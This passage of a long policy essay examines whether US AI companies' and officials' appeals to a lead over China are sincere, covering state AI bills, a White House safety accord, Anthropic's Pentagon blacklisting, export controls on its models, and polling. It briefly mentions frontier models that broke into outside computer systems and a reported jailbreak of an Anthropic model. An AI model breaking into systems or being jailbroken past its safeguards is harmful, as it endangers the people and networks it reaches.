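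Trump kept returning to the size of the lead. On 26 September he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and that the people asking for them wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). By Amodei's reasoning, a large lead makes a slowdown possible, but Trump used it as a reason not to slow down. Johnson argued against slowing down because the lead could be lost. If Trump and Johnson are both right, no lead of any size would justify a binding rule. Their positions are compatible only if every extra month of lead is worth more than the safety that a month's delay could add. Bessent's remark roughly implied this, but neither he, Trump nor Johnson tried to show it.

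The officials also had an objection that did not depend on China. David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if what they saw in their labs frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face enormous claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Bessent said in a television interview that the companies wanted a "liability shield" from the government and would not get one. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

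That invitation is hard to reconcile with the warnings about China. If all the leading American developers slowed down by three months, the national lead would shrink by the same amount whether Congress had ordered the delay or their chief executives had agreed to it. Sacks and Bessent may have expected only one or two companies to slow down while their American competitors carried on, in which case the country would lose little. They may have doubted that any company would slow down, or cared less about the delay than about who would be responsible for it. Bessent, at least, said openly that responsibility was his concern. His suspicion had some basis in OpenAI's March 2025 proposals, in which Lehane had asked for protection from liability in return for voluntary cooperation.

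Telling companies to slow down on their own also does not address Amodei's worry about falling behind American competitors. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break competition law.

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for decisive action to slow development, but neither he nor Johnson proposed concrete steps. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times report, quotes several experts in China who think the two American camps are closer than they seem because both are trying to keep China behind. One of them, the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down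 while they keep running".

It is too early to judge Ma's prediction, but the experts were right that the two camps share a premise. Amodei and Johnson both thought America must stay ahead. They disagreed about whether it could do so under stricter rules at home.

### The Washington summit and the White House accord

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days from 24 September. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to set up a channel for handling serious incidents, and to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*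 that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes the summit as a modest step that left the competition over technology unresolved. Some analysts still thought the working groups were useful because they could keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In early October Bessent was planning to propose an emergency notification system to Beijing, as Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)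 notes that neither side had committed to slowing down.

If these talks led both governments to expect testing before release, Chinese developers would also wait, and an American testing law would reduce the national lead by less. Trump showed no interest in going that far. He said on 29 September that governing AI together with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report. He asked of more cooperation in general, "Why would I want to do anything?" Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi.

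That afternoon, at the White House, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) sets out its terms in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train or deploy frontier models are to have four layers of control:

- systems that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other computers
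- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that at the same lunch the executives discussed how to make data centres more popular, and Trump warned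 that the data centres would have to go overseas if local opposition continued.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have made them hire outside auditors. In the 2026 accord, all three promised to use outside auditors or evaluators and to add a board committee that SB 1047 had not required. An audit takes as much of a developer's time whether or not the law requires it, and China was closer behind in 2026 than in 2024, so the delay from auditing can't have been what made the bill unacceptable. Circumstances had also changed, since several of the companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. SB 1047 also had the rule on releases and the threat of lawsuits, but those are reasons to resist legal liability, and they would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

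### What the fights have in common

The table compares the seven disputes. The third column gives the argument people based on the national lead, whether or not they named China.

| Fight | What was at stake | Argument from the national lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety protocols, audits, limits on risky releases | The bill would let China take the lead | Newsom vetoed it, citing its focus on large models |
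| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Whether states could enforce AI laws | A patchwork of laws would let China surge ahead | The Senate removed the ban |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | State rules could hand China the lead | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | A limit on risky releases, later mostly disclosure | Such rules would weaken America against its rivals | Hochul signed a lighter version |
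| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and financial pressure on states | Companies need freedom from state rules to win the race | Trump signed it, but state laws stayed in force |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | Federal duties in exchange for three years of preemption | A single framework would keep America in the lead | Sponsors moved part of it into a separate bill |
| Slowdown, September 2026 | Common limits on the pace of development | Strict rules would lose the race to China | Companies signed a voluntary accord |

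People used the argument against both heavy and light rules, but its target changed. Against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz could say that one bill would make America lose its lead. That was much harder to say of SB 53, so opponents of state regulation talked more about the combined burden of fifty states' laws. In September 2026 Johnson argued against a moratorium that the leading advocate of a slowdown had not requested. In both later cases, the opponents argued against something more burdensome than the actual proposal. Treating the state laws together is fair if their texts show that the burdens add up, but that defence doesn't apply to the moratorium argument.

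It is hard to show that the argument decided any of the outcomes. Those who used it lost the vote on the ten-year ban and failed to stop SB 53. They won on SB 1047, but the governor gave other reasons for his decision. Since they made roughly the same argument every time, it can't by itself explain why they sometimes won and sometimes lost. It most plausibly decided the December order and the refusal to regulate in September 2026, because the people who made those decisions gave the race as a reason. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, so he already opposed such rules. He has also said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Someone who believes that would probably reject a licensing law whatever China was doing.

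The argument may have worked less visibly, by making officials reluctant to propose strict rules. Wiener left most of the demanding parts of SB 1047 out of his next bill, and New York's legislators gave up their rule on releases. Fear of a veto is the more obvious explanation, and it would be enough to account for both decisions.

### Other explanations

Money is one alternative explanation. Besides the website against SB 1047 and Meta's advertisements, the industry had ties to the administration. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that Michael Kratsios, another senior technology adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. These ties could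 explain why the White House opposed state laws. They explain much less about the Senate, where wealthy companies could not save the ten-year ban.

Federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, explains the Senate vote better. Republican states had passed AI laws too, often to protect children or performers, and their officials did not want Congress to cancel them. A senator could be hostile to China and still vote to let Tennessee protect its musicians. The same attachment to state power made it hard to put preemption in the defence bill and gave critics of the 2026 draft a reason to object, even though the draft came with federal safety rules.

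Differing state laws also burden companies, so a company could object to them for reasons unrelated to China. Google asked for preemption in March 2025 without citing China, and even Anthropic prefers a single national standard. The size of the burden depends on how the laws differ. California and New York set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a company that always meets the stricter one satisfies both, paying for some legal advice and losing almost no time. The burden would be much greater if one state required developers to test a model in a way that another prohibited, or if several states each required their own approval before release.

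None of the frontier safety laws passed by the end of 2025 requires that kind of approval. If a state did require it, a single federal approval process would protect the national lead better than fifty separate state ones, especially if it were fast. That would be an argument for Congress to write a good law before it overrides the states. In 2025 the House did the opposite, approving a ten-year ban with no federal standard to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

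## What companies and the government did when the claim was tested

American AI companies have had to decide whether to turn away Chinese customers, keep private models they could have published, and refuse money from authoritarian governments. These decisions are better evidence of how much the companies care about the national lead than their filings are, because a company gives something up when it makes such a sacrifice and gives up nothing when it cites China to oppose a state law. In 2026 the government had to decide how much control to leave a few companies over their models, after executives had told officials for years that those models were vital to national security.

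### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions on sales in China and other countries it considers authoritarian to cover companies majority-owned from those countries. It reasoned that a foreign subsidiary could obtain the technology and further military uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). An executive put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that means $100 million to $300 million a year, it was 2 to 6 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which the company then put at over $5 billion a year.

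A company that cared only about its own lead would probably not have imposed this ban, because the customers it turned away could go to OpenAI or Google. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic was the only frontier developer with such a rule. The ban is therefore fairly good evidence of sincerity, but it did little for the national lead, because a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could still use other American suppliers.

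Anthropic also had commercial reasons. Chhabra accused Chinese labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American ones, and those labs would find Claude harder to copy with fewer accounts. Anthropic had also just won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and a military supplier benefits from looking strict about China. But these gains were uncertain, and the company could be fairly sure of losing the revenue.

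### Selling chips to China

Nvidia has much more to lose. Huang told investors in May 2025 that export controls had in effect closed a $50 billion Chinese market to American companies. He argues that selling there would deny customers to Huawei and lead Chinese developers to build their AI on American chips.

Chhabra argued the opposite, that Beijing will buy American chips only until it can replace them, because it wants to be independent of foreign technology while making other countries dependent on China. He thought China had done this in 5G networks, relying on foreign suppliers to fill gaps until its own companies could compete. He urged the government not to allow sales of chips like Nvidia's H200, and predicted that relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Six days later, on 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia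 could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing then discouraged Chinese labs from buying the H200, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. Officials wanted to push demand towards Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that they agree with Huang that American sales hurt Huawei. But it also suggests that they won't let China become dependent on Nvidia, and that dependence is the main strategic benefit Huang promises.

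Graylin and Rosenwasser think chip controls have failed, because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions. Chhabra responds by asking where the competition would be without the controls. Neither side can observe that, so the narrowing gap doesn't settle whether the controls failed.

Nvidia's conduct is consistent with concern for America's lead in chips, since a bigger share of the Chinese market adds to that lead. It is hard to reconcile with concern for America's lead in models, because a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back more than anything else. Huang may well believe his theory, but it never requires him to give up a sale, and Nvidia's conduct is also what earns it the most money.

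### Why support for chip controls proves little

A company's conduct is evidence of sincerity to the extent that a sincere company would be more likely to act that way than an insincere one. Suppose a developer that truly feared a Chinese lead would have a 90 percent chance of supporting chip controls. One that cared only about profit might still have a 70 percent chance, because the controls hold back Moonshot and Z.ai, which sell cheaper substitutes for its models, and Nvidia bears most of the cost. An observer who began with even odds that Anthropic was sincere should then move only to nine to seven after seeing it support the controls.

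The ban on Chinese-owned customers is more informative. If a sincere developer would adopt it half the time and a purely commercial one a tenth of the time, an observer who started at even odds should move to five to one that the developer is sincere. These probabilities are guesses, but the order seems right. The same support for chip controls would be very strong evidence of sincerity if it came from Nvidia.

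A developer would give stronger evidence by helping its American competitors at its own expense, or by doing something that cost it money without weakening its rivals. For example, it could pay for expensive protection of its model weights before any law required it, or support limits on exporting its own models. It could also leave China out of its argument when opposing a rule that would cost it money but not slow it down.

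### Publishing models

Meta has published the weights of its Llama models since 2023. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them from most technology companies. He also pointed out that Meta doesn't rely on selling access to models for its income, so it loses less than OpenAI would by giving them away.

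That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model to gather and process intelligence. Meta replied that this broke its terms of use, and that one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's spending on its own AI. A developer can do little to enforce such terms once the weights are public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at other points, however. Within a year of the Reuters report, the advocacy group that Meta helped fund was warning Americans that state laws could let China surge ahead.

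How much a release shrinks the national lead depends on whether the model is better than what Chinese developers already have. Chinese developers had little to learn from Amazon's Ergo, which was already behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Llama probably helped them more in 2023, when they had fewer good models of their own.

There is also a respectable argument that America loses influence if it doesn't publish open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, it presented them as an American and democratic foundation for the world to build on.

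This fits a concern about whose AI other countries use, but not a concern about keeping powerful abilities out of Chinese hands. A company that publishes a model better than any Chinese one has chosen influence over secrecy. That may be the right choice, but the company can't easily claim that the lead is too important to give up a week of it for a disclosure law.

### Gulf data centres and Gulf money

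In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI described its programme of deals with foreign governments as a way to spread democratic AI. The Emirates are not a democracy, so the deal fits the aim of keeping a rich country from depending on Chinese technology better than it fits the language of democratic values. Critics worried that chips or models could leak to China through G42, which had used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies, though it said it had cut those ties.

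Chhabra's formula for exports was American models on American chips in American data centres. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government's export programme should not become a vehicle for approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Their warning also applies to Abu Dhabi. OpenAI wanted cheap power, capital and customers there whether or not China was competing for them, so the strategic benefit lies in the conditions that Washington attached, such as limits on who may use the chips.

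Anthropic's record is mixed. In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would enrich authoritarian rulers and said he was unhappy about it. But he wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He still opposed building large training clusters there, arguing that a government can seize or exploit hardware on its soil but gets little power from a minority stake.

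That distinction is reasonable, and it also lets Anthropic take the money. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025, days before the ban on Chinese-owned customers. Amodei's reason for accepting Gulf money was to protect Anthropic's lead. Protecting that lead helps America's lead only if the country needs Anthropic at the frontier as well as OpenAI and Google.

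### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

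On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. In both cases, the company would not set conditions on a product the state considered strategic.

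Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and a few days later he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Neither he nor any of his predecessors had given an American company that designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

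Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, section 3252 of the defence code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. It lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier to sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and tell Congress why. The section does not let him bind other agencies or bar contractors from doing any business with the supplier. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also allows officials to exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

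Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department is running it, and the government did not rebut this. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

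On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, had denied the company a fair hearing, and had not shown that Anthropic met the definition in section 3252. She wrote that the government could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case arose from Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual limits on Claude (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). He concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.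 At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the judges also disagreed about what counts as a risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested at the hearing that an unpredictable model from a supplier the department doesn't trust might count as one. Lin thought every AI model is unpredictable in this way, so only the distrust was specific to Anthropic, and that came largely from the company's public criticism.

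On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

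The department's best argument, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the department's side, raises this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Officers do need to know that their tools will work. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid every contractor to deal with the company.

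The dispute also exposed a problem with Anthropic's argument. In December, Chhabra had told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put national security first, and that the government must bring the best abilities of all American frontier labs to the military. Officials who accept this will want to decide what national security requires. Anthropic answered that some uses of AI undermine the democratic values that the lead is supposed to protect. Its refusal put hundreds of millions of dollars or more at risk, by its own estimate. That is strong evidence that the company means what it says about democracy, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic fears China, since the company put its limits on those uses ahead of supplying the American military.

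### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which Anthropic had long wanted the government to use more strictly against China. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

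The Commerce Department's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It warned that applying this standard to all frontier developers would "essentially halt" their new releases. Anthropic was defending its product, but the government published nothing at the time that outsiders could use to check the company's account.

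The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, "including deemed export". The company had added safeguards in the meantime, the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports, and it restored access on 1 July.

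This is a rare case in which we can count the days a frontier developer lost to a government measure. Customers lost access to the models for more than two weeks, longer than the delay one would expect from a disclosure law. The effect on research is harder to judge. Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep using the models, but Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, though some of them will be citizens by now. The national lead probably suffered little, because OpenAI and Google kept working.

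Graylin and Rosenwasser think the loss of trust did more harm. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off, and a Japanese lab promoted its own as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to American policy. The advertising may have been a response, and the order may have brought Z.ai customers. But training a model takes longer than a day, so the order can't have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2.

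Days before the order, Amodei had asked for a government power to block unsafe releases, with safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration then used "exactly that authority" on Anthropic, which isn't quite right because it leaves out the safeguards. Anthropic repeated in its statement that it supported such a power if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A sceptic will notice that Anthropic supports export controls when they hurt Nvidia's business and objects when they hurt its own. But it objected to the evidence and the procedure, and it obeyed the order the same day.

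### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. It included a statement that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. An article in Just Security explains that he would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to impose either requirement lawfully, and that he neither relied on an existing one nor got a new one.

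OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at officials' request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

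This was a request with no legal order behind it, so OpenAI could have refused. But Commerce had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a company's best model without warning. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, therefore calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Writers on the right have reached the same view. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer says he had predicted from the start that the order would create an involuntary approval system. OpenAI might still have agreed without any threat, since it wanted good relations with the government and the delay was short.

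The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. A developer that has not seen the terms can't plan for the delay, and outsiders can't judge whether it is worthwhile.

Thirteen months after Altman called prior approval "disastrous", OpenAI was waiting for officials' approval under rules the public couldn't read. OpenAI also didn't get the deal Lehane had proposed, which would have exchanged voluntary information for relief from state laws. The government got early access and influence over release dates, but California and New York kept their laws.

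### Strategic assets and state control

If AI will decide which country is strongest, a government has reason to override state laws that slow American developers. It has at least as much reason to decide who may use the best models, when companies may release them and what the military may do with them. Executives who used the China argument against state laws therefore also gave the government a reason to control their companies' models. This makes the argument an unreliable way of avoiding regulation, even for a company that uses it only for that purpose.

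Companies also found that rules they had opposed were gentler than the measures they got. SB 53 applies to every developer above a known size and sets deadlines in advance, whereas the June order named one company and took effect at once. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a government that says AI should not be regulated but intervenes in one company after another without clear rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by late June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation.

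None of this shows that executives' speeches caused the government to act. Conner traces the June executive order to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, which would have alarmed officials whatever anyone had said about China. The speeches may have made intervention easier to defend, but the old procurement and export laws existed regardless.

The government may also have had different motives. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he banned it from federal agencies, and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and betrayal. Neither mentioned China. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, senior White House officials were discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, which would be odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage.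 Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June export order came from the same feud rather than from serious fear of the model.

That explanation fits the Pentagon's designation, where a court examined the internal documents. It is less convincing for the measures on releases. OpenAI had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems and was on much better terms with the administration, yet officials held back GPT-5.6 as well. They may have wanted partly to look even-handed after singling out Anthropic. But Conner, a severe critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos and Fable may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar.

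## Whether the China argument persuades the public

Companies put the China argument to voters as well as to officials. If enough voters feared a Chinese lead, politicians could reject domestic rules at less political risk. Pollsters have often asked Americans about the speed of AI development, safety and China, but hardly anyone has tested whether hearing the argument changes their answers.

### Experiments on messages about China

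Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on American attitudes, tested whether messages about an arms race persuade people. They describe the experiment in the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Every respondent first read that analysts believed the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A randomly chosen group then read one of three short news articles, and the researchers compared their answers with those of respondents who read none. One article quoted a senior national security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

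Respondents then rated how far they agreed with two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The article about staying ahead of China barely changed either answer. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

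This doesn't show that the China argument fails. Even the people given no article had read about the arms race, so the experiment measured the effect of adding one more message. The outcomes were support for military spending and for cooperation, and someone could support both without having a view on whether California should make developers publish safety plans. The Musk result is also hard to interpret, because the Hawking article contained the same warning about war and had no comparable effect.

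Researchers do not appear to have published a newer experiment that presents the executives' argument to people and then asks their opinion of a domestic rule. Other messages about AI have changed opinions on regulation, however. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those who read a positive message became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A warning about a rival may affect opinion differently from good news about AI.

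*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* is closer in subject, but its sample is far too small. The experimenter recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the LessWrong forum and asked about half of them to imagine being president when China achieved an AI breakthrough. All 42 then estimated how likely four kinds of cooperation between the two countries were, so the experiment measured what they predicted rather than what they wanted.

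A good experiment would use wording from real advertisements or testimony and include a group that read nothing about China. It would ask about a particular rule, such as a 60-day wait before release, and tell some respondents how long the American lead is. Another group should read both the China argument and the reply to it, since voters in a real campaign hear both sides. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent. They could also run a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical rules whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries and found, for example, that Americans preferred the government to have authority over AI instead of companies. If one feature were the number of months a rule took off the national lead, the answers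 would show how much of the lead people would give up for a given protection.

### Polls on speed and safety

Polls can at least show how people choose when they are asked about a tradeoff. The best-known example, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall), reports on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Seventy-nine percent of Republicans chose the rules.

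In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent must therefore have wanted both the lead and the rules, which is coherent if the rules don't slow development enough to lose the lead. But the trade-off question did not mention China, and "more slowly" could mean a delay of a week or ten years. Gallup also did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and the phrase "data security" may have attracted people who mostly worry about their bank details.

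Unlike Gallup, Fox News named China in its poll question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in the December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach to manage the risks. The share in favour of speed was about twice that in Gallup's survey. Naming China may explain some of that difference, but Gallup also surveyed adults in general, not just registered voters, and recorded people who were unsure.

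In April 2026 the polling company Change Research made 2,702 registered voters choose between stricter AI rules and America's lead, and told them that the rules might mean giving up that lead to China. Although this wording was unfavourable to regulation, a majority chose the rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In another survey by the company a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development. In a 2024 poll covered by TIME, 63 percent of voters wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries like China. Americans thus seem to favour something close to Amodei's combination of holding China back and regulating at home.

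Polls that ask only about leadership give a different impression, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered.

| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Whether it is important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries | 79% said yes |
| Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) | How important it is for America to lead the world in AI | 43% said extremely or very important |
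| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keeping rules or developing AI as fast as possible | 80% to 9% for keeping rules |
| Balara, 2025 | A careful approach or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules or the lead over China | A majority for stricter rules |

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly agrees with the White House's view of AI as a race for dominance. The survey asked people to rate the importance of leadership from 0 to 10 without weighing it against other priorities. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll that found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than leading China. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned that poll, represents actors, musicians and writers, who have an obvious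 interest in the result.

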